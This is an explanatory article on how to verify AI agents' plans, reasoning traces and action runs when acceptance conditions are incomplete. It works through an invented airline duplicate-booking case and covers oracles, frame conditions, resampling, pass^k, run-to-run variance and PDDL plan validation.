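# Verifying plans, reasoning traces and action sequences when the specification is incomplete

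## Plans, reasoning traces and incomplete acceptance conditions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a payment. A person sets the task in ordinary language. The agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next one, often for dozens of steps, until it stops or somebody stops it. Verifying an agent means deciding whether what it plans to do, or has done, is acceptable. Engineers could automate much of that decision if the people who set tasks wrote down everything they cared about, but most of the difficulty in verification arises because they usually don't.

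### What an agent leaves behind

Verification can start from a plan, a reasoning trace or an action sequence.

A plan is a sequence of intended actions that the agent writes before carrying any of them out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines it as a finite sequence π = (a₁, …, aₙ) of "grounded" actions from the agent's set of tools, each paired with the state of the world just before it. By this definition, "cancel the duplicate booking" is not yet an action, because it does not name a booking. The plan is the only thing a verifier can examine before the agent acts, so little is lost if the verifier rejects a bad one. But the agent may depart from the plan at the first unexpected result.

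The reasoning trace is the text the model writes as it works towards an answer or an action. Anyone who wants to know why the agent cancelled one booking and kept the other will look there first. Researchers disagree about how faithful this text is, meaning how well it reflects what produced the action. Some developers withhold the trace or show only a summary.

The action sequence consists of the actions the agent actually took, in order. The actions leave a log of tool calls and their results, as well as changes in the world.

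A run is one execution of a task, from the starting state to the end, and the run record is its log. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes four kinds of information at each step: the model's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took, and what the environment returned. Many agents alternate between reasoning and acting, so there may never be a complete plan, only the run record. Agents that fix software faults often take more than 40 steps, and the record of a long run can exceed a hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

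### The duplicate booking

An invented case shows what can go wrong. A passenger writes to an airline's customer-service agent that she seems to have booked the same flight twice, and asks it to cancel the duplicate and refund it. The airline's database holds two bookings in her name for that flight, A and B, and a third, C, for the flight home. Booking A includes a seat for which she paid extra. Booking B does not. The airline's developers have written two acceptance conditions, that is, conditions that a run must meet to be acceptable:

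1. one of the two bookings for the flight has the status "cancelled";
2. the payment system holds a refund for that booking.

Suppose the agent cancels A without asking the passenger anything. The airline's system ties the return flight, C, to A, so it cancels C too. The first refund request times out, the agent sends it again, and both go through. Both written conditions hold, but the passenger has lost her seat and her flight home, and has received twice the money she was due.

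What the developers left out is easy to list afterwards:

- the agent cancels the right one of the two bookings;
- it gets the passenger's confirmation before it cancels;
- it issues one refund only;
- it leaves her other bookings untouched.

### Verifiers and their errors

A verifier is any program, model or person that accepts a plan, trace or run, rejects it, or returns no verdict. A false acceptance occurs when the verifier accepts something unacceptable, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects something acceptable. A program that checks the airline's two conditions against the database falsely accepts the run above.

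A program that reads only the booking table cannot determine whether the passenger agreed to the cancellation, so it should return the third outcome, no verdict, and report that point as "unknown". If it instead reports a pass whenever it finds no violation, any condition it cannot observe could lead to a false acceptance.

Software testers have worked with these ideas for decades, under the name of test oracles. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a partial function from test activities to true or false, where "partial" means that for some inputs the function has no value at all. That is the no-verdict case. They then imagine a ground truth G, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and compare the actual oracle D with it. For a run r:

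- D is sound if D(r) ⇒ G(r): everything it accepts is acceptable, so it makes no false acceptances.
- D is complete if G(r) ⇒ D(r): it accepts everything acceptable, so it makes no false rejections.

A verifier can trivially be sound by accepting nothing, or complete by accepting everything. A verifier that returns no verdict on an acceptable run is incomplete, even though it has rejected nothing. Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that nobody knows the ground truth G except in trivial cases. They also allow for probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1. This suits a language model whose judgement of the same run varies between readings.

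Both definitions concern the verifier's answers, which can be wrong because the verifier's own code is faulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tests this possibility by injecting defects into the code that scores an agent benchmark's airline and retail tasks.

### Partial specifications

The airline's code could be flawless and still pass the bad run, because the fault lies in the conditions. A partial specification is a set of written acceptance conditions that omits some that matter, so more behaviours satisfy it than are acceptable. Let W(r) mean that run r meets every written condition. If each written condition is correct as far as it goes, then every good run meets them all, G(r) ⇒ W(r), but the converse fails. A verifier that checks exactly W is therefore complete but unsound. It never rejects a good run, but it wrongly accepts exactly those runs where W(r) is true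 and G(r) is false.

Adding conditions can shrink W to G only if the added conditions are themselves correct. Suppose the developers add a rule that the agent must ask for confirmation in a separate message. If a passenger opens with "cancel B, I confirm, don't write back", the agent must either send a message she asked not to receive or fail the check. The verifier gains some soundness but loses completeness. Much of the argument over written rules is about how often this trade is worth making.

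*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), drawing on work by Stoica and colleagues, distinguishes between a clear definition of the task and clear criteria for checking the result, both of which prompts to agents tend to lack. The passenger's message does not identify the duplicate, and it gives the airline no test for whether the agent has dealt with it properly.

Incompleteness also affects how to read the most useful summary number in the field. Dantas and colleagues define the safe success rate as

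SSR = (number of tasks completed correctly with π ⊨ φ) / (number of all tasks)

where φ is a safety property and π ⊨ φ means that the plan satisfies it. They take φ to be a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, such as "authentication comes before data access". The rate improves on a plain completion rate because an agent cannot raise it by breaking φ. It still depends on φ. If the developers forgot the return flight when they wrote φ, a run that deletes the return flight can count as a safe success.

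### What must change and what must not

The two conditions the airline wrote are postconditions, which describe what must be true when the task is done. A frame condition describes what the task must leave unchanged, such as "her other bookings stay as they were". People readily write postconditions because a postcondition is more or less the request itself. They tend to forget frame conditions, although there are far more of them.

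The name comes from a problem in early AI. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) tried to prove by formal logic that a person can start a conversation with someone by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof failed because nothing in their axioms implied that a person who has a telephone still has it after opening the book. They had to add that as a separate hypothesis, and they recognised that with n actions and m facts that can vary, one might need mn statements about what does not change. For an agent with 20 tools and a database of 10,000 bookings, that would be 200,000 statements. One solution they proposed was to declare what each action changes and presume that everything else stays the same.

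McCarthy and Hayes asked what a reasoner may infer about an action, whereas a verifier needs a requirement. Software engineers met the problem in that form when they specified procedures, and *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses it. The presumption that nothing else changes is a good first draft of such a requirement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example "Never delete files outside the working directory", which is a good frame condition of this blanket kind. In the airline's case, the blanket presumption is false because a proper cancellation also frees a seat on the aircraft, may take back loyalty points, and sends an email. Somebody has to list the allowed side effects, and that list can be incomplete too.

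Confirmation before cancellation concerns the order of events, so it fits neither category. Two runs can end with identical databases even if the agent asked for confirmation first in only one of them.

### The oracle problem

The more general difficulty is what software testers call the oracle problem, which is how to tell correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that for many programs nobody has a practical way to decide whether an output is right, often because people wrote the program to find an answer they didn't already have.

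A program that squares its input is easy to check, since the output o must equal i² for every input i and a single line of code can test that. Barr and colleagues surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on oracles, the means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, and sorted them by where the information about correctness comes from. Of these, 317 used a formal specification, 245 derived the information from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 relied on obvious faults such as crashes. Only 56 dealt with the case where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to check the output, although the survey describes this case as the normal one in industry.

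Agents make the problem worse. Huo and colleagues argue that correctness for an agent is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can lead to different, equally acceptable responses, and what counts as acceptable can depend on who is asking. A tester therefore cannot check a response by comparing it with a single stored answer. Testers can also rely less on obvious faults such as crashes, because an agent can issue a refund twice without crashing anything.

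### Four ways a condition can be missing

It matters why a condition is missing, because the reason determines who could supply it.

An acceptance condition may be missing because nobody thought of it. The developers who wrote "the payment system holds a refund" were not imagining a timeout followed by a second request. Asking them in advance would not have helped much, because nobody knew to ask about that case. People usually discover such conditions when a run violates them.

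People also leave out conditions that seem too obvious to state, such as "don't cancel my flight home". *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents meet such expectations in 205 scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, but any reasonable person would want to keep active projects and files without a backup. In another, the user asks it to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor, but the thread contains internal comments on pricing. In each scenario, the agent could discover the relevant facts by inspecting its environment. GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met all the criteria in 48.3% of scenarios. That figure is a poor guide to everyday failure rates, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, who work at the data company Labelbox, kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.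 Newer models may also do better. The scenarios do show that ordinary requests can leave out important conditions.

A condition can also be fully written down, but in a document that the task does not quote. For example, the airline's staff manual may require confirmation before any cancellation, while neither the passenger's message nor the two acceptance conditions mention confirmation.

Finally, the person may not have decided. Our passenger has not noticed that A and B differ, so she has no view yet on which to keep. The paid seat suggests that she would rather give up B, but she may have bought B later because she wanted a more flexible fare. Until she chooses, there is no fact for a verifier to look up.

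*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a task's author knows a condition that the agent does not. It has 48 computer tasks, each written in seven versions, one complete and six with the goal, the context or the constraints left ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and executes its tool calls), attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The benchmark scores task completion and constraint compliance separately, both against the complete version.

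| Version of the task | Completed | Complied with constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most agents failed to finish when the goal was missing, so the problem was obvious. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished slightly more often than with full instructions, but every completed run broke a constraint. A verifier that checked only completion would have rated those runs as normal.

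It is reasonable to object that failing an agent for breaking a rule it never received is unfair to the agent. The zero is also partly due to the design, since restricted tools were deliberately placed within reach to see whether agents would use them, and the rate in ordinary use may differ. But the point about verifiers still holds, because the compliance column exists only because the constraints had been written down where the agents could not see them, and the airline has no such list.

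Researchers look for the missing evidence in five places. Some propose writing down more of the rules, preferably in a formal language, so that a program can check a plan in advance or a runtime monitor can check each action while the agent is running. Others would judge the end state, because a missing return flight shows in the database whatever the agent wrote along the way. A third group would judge the steps themselves, using either a model judge, which is a language model that reads the run record, often with a rubric of separately scored criteria, or a process reward model, which developers train to score individual steps. A fourth method compares many runs and checks whether their outputs relate as they should, which doesn't require knowing the right output. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends this for software built on language models. Under this approach, a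 reworded request from the same passenger should lead to the cancellation of the same booking. The fifth option is to ask the person who set the task, since only she can say whether she wants to keep A or B.

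## What one plan or one trace can show

Suppose that before it acts, the airline's agent writes a plan to cancel booking B, issue one refund and tell the passenger. In the reasoning trace above the plan, the agent concludes that B must be the duplicate because it has no paid seat. The developers want to learn from this one sample whether the plan is acceptable, whether the agent is reliable enough to serve other passengers, and whether it really chose B because B has no paid seat.

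If a verifier had every acceptance condition and a correct description of what each action does, it could decide from the plan alone whether the plan is acceptable. Reliability concerns how the agent behaves over many runs, so a single run provides only one sample. The trace alone also can't show whether the seat caused the agent's choice, because an agent that always cancels the second booking in the list could have written the same sentence about the seat. Researchers who study faithfulness therefore change the input and watch whether the choice changes.

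### Violations and passes

One violation is enough to reject a plan, provided the condition it breaks is correct. If the passenger's other bookings must not change and step three deletes her flight home, the plan fails regardless of its other steps.

A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows that a plan is acceptable only if the written conditions and the verifier's model of the world are both complete. Developers can easily overlook the second requirement. Suppose they have added the missing frame condition, "her other bookings stay as they were". To check a plan against it, the verifier has to predict what each action would change, but its description of "cancel" covers only the status of the booking that the agent names. The real system also cancels any return flight tied to that booking. The verifier therefore predicts that cancelling A will leave the return flight, C, in place, and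 it falsely accepts the plan even though the right condition was on the list. Checking the database after the run would reveal the mistake, but only once the flight had been cancelled.

### How much a pass is worth

An incomplete check still carries some information, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. It needs three numbers: the share of the agent's plans that are acceptable, the share of acceptable plans that pass, and the share of unacceptable plans that pass. Take some invented figures. Of the agent's plans, 60% are acceptable, and the checks pass 95% of the acceptable ones and 40% of the unacceptable ones. An over-strict condition might account for the 5% of good plans that fail. The 40% could be plans whose only faults concern conditions that nobody wrote down. Then

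P(acceptable | pass) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.73 ≈ 0.78.

Now give the agent a hard task, on which only 5% of its plans are acceptable, and keep the checks as they are. The probability falls to 0.0475 / 0.4275 ≈ 0.11. Counting plans makes it easier to see why:

| Of 10,000 plans | Ordinary task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 6,000 | 500 |
| Acceptable and pass | 5,700 | 475 |
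| Unacceptable and pass | 1,600 | 3,800 |
| Share of passing plans that are acceptable | 0.78 | 0.11 |

On either task, a pass multiplies the odds that a plan is acceptable by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which is a modest increase when the odds on the hard task start at 1 to 19. For the developers to be 95% sure of any plan that passed, the checks could pass at most 7.5% of unacceptable plans on the ordinary task and at most 0.26% on the hard one. The same checks can therefore be adequate for routine requests but nearly useless for difficult ones, where people most want to rely on them.

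Running the same program on the same plan again gives the same verdict, so it adds no evidence. Using several model judges may not help much more, because a plausible mistake tends to fool them all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight model judges. Extra judging did help on a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

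The 40% in the calculation also depends on the agent, since different agents make different mistakes. Iyengar measured the equivalent figure, the share of wrong programs that passed, for 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The original tests were the verifier and a much larger set of tests was the ground truth. The share rose with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, both old models by now. On the same problems, however, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that a program that passed was more likely to be wrong if it came from a weaker model.

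These findings are compatible because they concern different probabilities. Iyengar's figure is the chance that a wrong program passes, while Stroebl and colleagues studied the chance that a passing program is wrong. Suppose that the weak model gets 10% of programs right, the strong one gets 90%, and every correct program passes. With Iyengar's two rates, a passing program is correct with probability 0.88 if the weak model wrote it and 0.97 if the strong one did. A larger share of the strong model's wrong programs pass, but it writes far fewer of them. Developers who switch to a better model should therefore measure again how often their checks pass wrong programs, even if they expect the overall result to improve.

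### Trying again until a plan passes

Developers often let an agent try again when a verifier rejects its plan, which is called resampling. On the hard task, each plan passes with probability 0.4275, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.5725¹⁰, or 99.6%. But the plan that passes is acceptable with probability only 0.11, no matter how many were rejected before it, because every attempt comes from the same agent and faces the same checks.

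Iyengar gives the general formula. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both acceptable and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. If attempts at a task are independent of one another, the probability of ending up with an acceptable plan after at most N attempts is

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that anything passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the share of passing plans that are acceptable, and N does not appear in it. With the hard task's numbers, a = 0.0475 and s = 0.4275, the outcomes are:

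| Attempts allowed | Acceptable plan goes ahead | Unacceptable plan goes ahead | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 38.0% | 57.3% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 88.5% | 0.4% |

Resampling has more than doubled the chance of a good outcome, but the system now usually does the wrong thing, where before it usually stopped and asked for help. A batch of ten plans contains at least one acceptable plan 40% of the time, but the checks can't identify it.

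If tasks differ in difficulty, a plan that passes only after several rejected attempts is less likely to be acceptable. Suppose half of the airline's tasks are ordinary and half are hard, and nobody can tell in advance which is which. A plan that passes on the first attempt is acceptable with probability 0.53. If the first four attempts are rejected and the fifth passes, the probability is 0.16, because the task is very probably a hard one. Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern on HumanEval, where most problems were either easy or very hard for a given model, so late passes came mainly from the hard ones and were more often false.

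They then asked how many attempts are worth making. For each model they sampled 200 programs per problem. For each program that passed, they awarded one point if it was correct and deducted a penalty if it was wrong. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they deducted nothing for computation. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The exact numbers won't carry over to agents, because the verifier made no false rejections and the tasks were short programs. The ceiling a/s still applies to agents, since the algebra doesn't depend on what the attempts are.

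A developer can estimate that ceiling before building the loop. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired each of 12 models as solver with each of 12 models as verifier, and the solver tried each problem up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. Measuring the verifier's errors once predicted the resulting gain in accuracy, and did so better for ten attempts than for three. Someone still has to label a sample of plans as acceptable or not, accounting for the conditions that the checks omit. Resampling leaves the agent unchanged, whereas training it against a verifier can make false acceptances more common.

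### How much clean runs show about reliability

A developer who wants to know how often the agent fails needs repeated runs. Suppose that n independent runs contain no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean set is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If every run is clean, a failure rate above the bound would have produced that result less than 5% of the time. After one clean run, the bound is 95%, because an agent that fails 19 times in 20 still has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a single run. Ten clean runs lower the bound to 26%, and 59 lower it to just under 5%. Getting it below 1% takes 299. When n is large, the bound after n clean runs is approximately 3/n.

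The bound covers only the failures that the checks can detect. The airline's developers could run the duplicate-booking request 59 times, find a cancelled booking and a matching refund every time, and conclude that the agent fails less than 5% of the time, even if it had cancelled the flight home in all 59 runs. More runs would tighten the bound on detectable failures but would not reveal this one.

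Repeating one request also shows little about other requests. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of about 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. For estimating success on tasks in general, the correct standard error is 7.3 points, because there are only 20 tasks. More runs of the same tasks barely reduce it, and they can't correct for a set of tasks that doesn't resemble what real customers ask for.

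### Success in every run

An average success rate is a poor guide to consistency, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k alongside *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. For one task, pass^k is the probability that all k independent runs succeed, and for a benchmark it is the average of that probability over the tasks. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task and eight passengers send the same request, the chance that it serves all eight properly is pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. The older measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, suits someone who can try several times and keep the best result, which the passenger can't.

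Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely on pass^k. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds on nine of them and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but the first has a pass^8 of 0.43 and the second has 0.90. Many people would prefer the second agent, because its developers can find the task it fails and stop assigning it. A single run of each task might well show nine successes out of ten for both agents.

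The 2024 τ-bench results showed some of each pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So it completed some tasks almost every time, while its success on many others varied from run to run. Later models do better, and later versions of the benchmark have corrected some of the tasks.

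Estimating pass^k takes a fair number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, Yao and colleagues estimate it as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all groups of k runs that contain no failure. Ten successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^8 of 1. Nine successes give 0.2, because only a fifth of the groups of eight leave out the failed run. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the eighth power gives 0.43, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. They also warn against treating ten successes in ten runs as certainty, which agrees with the 26% bound above.

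Like the bound, pass^k doesn't reflect errors that the verifier misses. τ-bench compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks the agent's messages for required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run could pass both tests even if the agent processed a return without the customer's confirmation.

### What repeated runs have found

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest set of repeats, 60,000 runs. It tested every combination of three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent tries to fix a real software fault, and automated tests check the result. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model should in theory repeat itself exactly.

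Across the combinations tested, the best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Many published improvements are only two or three points. By one calculation, a researcher needs about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point difference reliably, and 36 to detect a one-point difference.

The figures for individual tasks are more useful to someone about to trust a single run. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for this kind of work, fixed 34.4% of the faults in an average run. It fixed 52.9% at least once in five runs but only 15.5% in all five, so it fixed 37.4% in some runs but not others.

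Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair, at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run mentioned searching for a particular piece of code, and the other mentioned checking the source code. The first run searched a single file and eventually put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the fault. The two phrases express the same view of the problem, and someone reading either trace alone would have no reason to think the outcome depended on the wording.

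Repeated runs of the same configuration can also score very differently in scientific work. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, had a coding agent find and operate specialist models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. They tried 432 configurations, varying the size of the underlying model, the time limit, the amount of information and the instructions on reasoning and checking, and ran each five times on four tasks. On the three tasks where the specialist model was the better one, about 54% of the variance in scores among runs that clearly beat a trivial baseline came from repeating the same configuration. All the differences between configurations, including the step from no help to a full recipe for the task, accounted for less than half.

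Other results vary much less between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that the overall success rates of two models had standard deviations of only 0.7 and 1.2 points over three complete repeats. But an average can be steady even when results on individual tasks vary widely. If an agent's success on each of 500 tasks were a coin toss, its average would still have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, because the tosses mostly cancel out. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one coding agent's total score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale over five repeats, yet on 16 of the 32 test scenarios the agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

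Better models seem to be more consistent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents diagnosed the cause of each system failure three times. Agents using the weaker of two models solved 32–36% of cases in some passes but not all, compared with 7–8% for the stronger model, although the share solved at least once was only 2–7 points higher with the stronger model. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, compared with 78–79% for two other models. However, that 93% includes the 28% of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in all three runs.

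How much one run reveals depends on the model and the task, and that run alone cannot show how much. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation (2026)* reports an agent that passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats but passed only 12 of them every time. A single success on one of the other 12 would have looked the same as a success on a task the agent always passed.

### Branches that no run has entered

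A sample is also limited to the conditions that held during its runs. If the payment system answered promptly in every run, the sample contains no evidence about what the agent does when a refund request times out. A written plan has the same gap, because a single sequence of actions usually doesn't specify what happens if a step fails.

Suppose one refund request in 50 times out. A set of 59 runs will then contain about one timeout on average, and has a 30% chance of containing none. If one occurs and the agent handles it well, the developers have one clean run of that branch, which gives an upper bound of 95% on the agent's failure rate there. They would need nearly 3,000 ordinary runs to see 59 timeouts.

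Fault injection, in which the tester makes the tool fail on purpose, takes less work. Resending a refund request is right if the first one never reached the payment system, but it pays the passenger twice if the refund went through and only the reply was lost. A tester who simulates only a lost request will see the agent retry and mark the run as correct, even if the agent would also retry after a lost reply.

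Huo and colleagues observe that software frameworks for building agents rarely offer a way to inject such faults. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests concerned security, performance, resilience or similar requirements, and most of those concerned security. Benchmarks often exclude tool faults by design. Every database operation in τ-bench is a deterministic function, so the same request to an identical database can't time out in one run and succeed in the next. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses deterministic simulated tools for a good reason, to isolate the variation that comes from the model, but results of this kind apply only when tools work without faults.

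Some newer work does inject faults. Huo and colleagues mention ReliabilityBench, which subjects single agents to infrastructure failures. But a tester still has to think of a fault before injecting it, and there is no accepted measure of how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised an agent. Comparing an agent's behavior across deliberately varied runs can widen the search for faults, but it can't show that the list of variations is complete.

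### When one plan is enough

For a one-off task that is easy to reverse, checking the single plan may be all the verification that makes sense. Suppose someone wants an agent to move a dentist's appointment to Thursday. She doesn't need to know how the agent would perform in 59 runs, because there will be only one. She can read the plan, see that it names the right appointment and day, and let the agent proceed. If the result is wrong, she can move the appointment back.

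The Bayes calculation supports her. Going ahead with a passing plan is worthwhile on average if the harm from a bad plan, divided by the benefit of a good one, is less than the odds that the plan is acceptable. At a probability of 0.78, the odds are about 3.6 to 1, so she should go ahead unless a mistake would do more than 3.6 times as much harm as success would do good. At 0.11 the odds are 1 to 8, and the harm would have to be less than an eighth of the benefit. Stroebl and colleagues likewise accept that trying many times may be practical where little is at stake.

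Too much checking also does harm. When Iyengar used a model judge to screen the first attempt of an agent that fixes software faults, the share of faults the agent resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. This measure treats a wrong fix as no worse than no fix, which is reasonable for a draft that a programmer will review but not for an action such as cancelling a flight.

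Reversibility also depends on somebody noticing in time. The passenger who asked about her duplicate booking can get her flight home back if she notices the next morning that it is gone, but not if she finds out at the airport. She is least likely to check the things she never thought to mention, so a task can look reversible because nobody has thought about the part that isn't. She may make this request only once, but the airline handles such requests routinely. If it handles 10,000 a year, an agent with 59 clean runs could still be failing nearly 500 passengers a year, even counting only the failures that the airline's checks can detect.

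## Writing the rules down and checking them by machine

The airline's developers wrote down two conditions and now have a list of four more that they left out. The most direct response is to write those four down too, in a formal language, so that a program can check every plan and run against them.

A formal rule has advantages over other kinds of evidence. The program that evaluates it doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did or on a model's opinion of the run. It returns the same verdict on the same plan every time, and when it rejects a plan, the developers can see which rule failed and at which step. Adding a rule also never lets through a plan that the earlier rules rejected. If Wₙ is the set of plans that satisfy the first n rules, then Wₙ₊₁ ⊆ Wₙ. Once the developers have written "at most one refund per booking", no plan with two refunds for the same booking will pass, whichever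 model writes it. A model judge doesn't guarantee this, since a change to its prompt can make it miss faults that it used to catch.

A single rule can help a lot. On the invented hard task, 475 acceptable and 3,800 unacceptable plans in every 10,000 passed the checks, so the share of passing plans that were acceptable was 0.11. Resampling can't change that share, but a rule that caught half of the 3,800 and rejected no acceptable plans would raise it to 0.20.

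### Validating a plan

Researchers in automated planning have checked plans by machine for decades, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL model describes the world as a set of facts that are currently true. Each action has preconditions, which must be among those facts before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, give a compact definition of a valid plan. From an initial state s₀, the plan (a₁, …, aₙ) is valid for a goal G if

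pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ) for every step i, and G ⊆ sₙ.

VAL, a validator for PDDL plans that Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004, checks a plan against this kind of definition step by step. Suppose the initial facts are booked(A), booked(B) and booked(C), and the goal is cancelled(B), refunded(B), booked(A) and booked(C). The last two are frame conditions written as part of the goal.

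| Step | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about B | booked(B) | confirmed(B) | – |
| Cancel B | booked(B), confirmed(B) | cancelled(B) | booked(B) |
| Refund B | cancelled(B) | refunded(B) | – |

At each step, the validator checks that the preconditions are among the current facts, then applies the effects. At the end it compares the facts with the goal, and this plan passes. If the agent leaves out the first step, validation fails at "cancel B" because confirmed(B) is missing. Checking a plan takes only one pass through it, so it is usually far easier than finding one.

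The verdict depends on how the developers described the world. In this model, asking the passenger always produces a confirmation, although she might say no. The model also can't represent two refunds. A second "refund B" adds a fact that is already true, so the final state is the same and the plan still passes. To catch the mistake, the developers would have to record the amount refunded as a number or make "not yet refunded" a precondition.

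### When the description of the tools is incomplete

In PDDL, a fact stays the same after an action unless the action's description lists a change to it, much as McCarthy and Hayes proposed. If the description of "cancel" omits the effect on linked return flights, then after the agent cancels flight A, booked(C) stays true in the simulation for the linked return flight C.

In *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions* (2002), Garland and Lesh proposed ranking plans by the risks that such gaps create. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati turned the idea into a probability in *Robust Planning with Incomplete Domain Models* (2017). The modeller marks the preconditions and effects that an action might have. Each way of settling these uncertain points gives one completion of the model, so K points give 2ᴷ completions. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions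 in which it works:

R(π) = Σ Pr(D), summed over every completion D in which π reaches the goal.

Suppose that the developers are unsure of three facts about the airline's tools:

1. cancelling a booking also cancels any return flight tied to it;
2. the refund tool needs a payment reference;
3. cancelling a booking sends the passenger an email.

There are eight completions. For this comparison, the goal is to cancel and refund either A or B and keep the flight home.

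| Plan | Facts that would defeat it | Works in |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel A, refund A | Linked return flight, payment reference | 2 of 8 |
| Look up the reference, cancel A, refund A | Linked return flight | 4 of 8 |
| Look up the reference, cancel B, refund B | None | 8 of 8 |

If all eight completions are equally likely, the middle plan has a robustness of 0.5. If the developers think there is a 90% chance that cancelling A removes the return flight, its robustness drops to 0.1. Neither number is a failure rate, because the plan will work for every passenger in this position or for none, depending on whether the airline's system cancels linked flights.

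The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since 20 uncertain points give over a million completions. It also covers only the gaps that somebody has marked. If nobody suspects that cancelling A affects C, no completion includes that effect, and the middle plan gets a perfect score. Developers may therefore find the list of facts that would make a plan fail more useful than the score. They could settle the first of the three by cancelling a test booking.

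Other gaps concern the case at hand, such as whether A is tied to this passenger's return flight. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) keeps the facts an agent has observed separate from those a model has predicted. Predictions can help narrow down the candidate plans, but the verifier accepts a plan only if every precondition is an observed fact or follows from observed facts. An agent that lacks a fact must look it up. If three lookups each have at most a 1% chance of being wrong, an accepted plan is feasible with probability at least 97%. This guarantee assumes that the written preconditions are complete.

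### Rules about order

Many of the airline's conditions concern the order of events, which is awkward to express as a fact about one moment. Temporal logic, the most common formal basis among the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, states such conditions directly. "No cancellation of B before confirmation" becomes

¬cancel(B) W confirm(B),

where W means "until, or forever". The agent doesn't cancel B until the passenger confirms, and if she never confirms, it never cancels.

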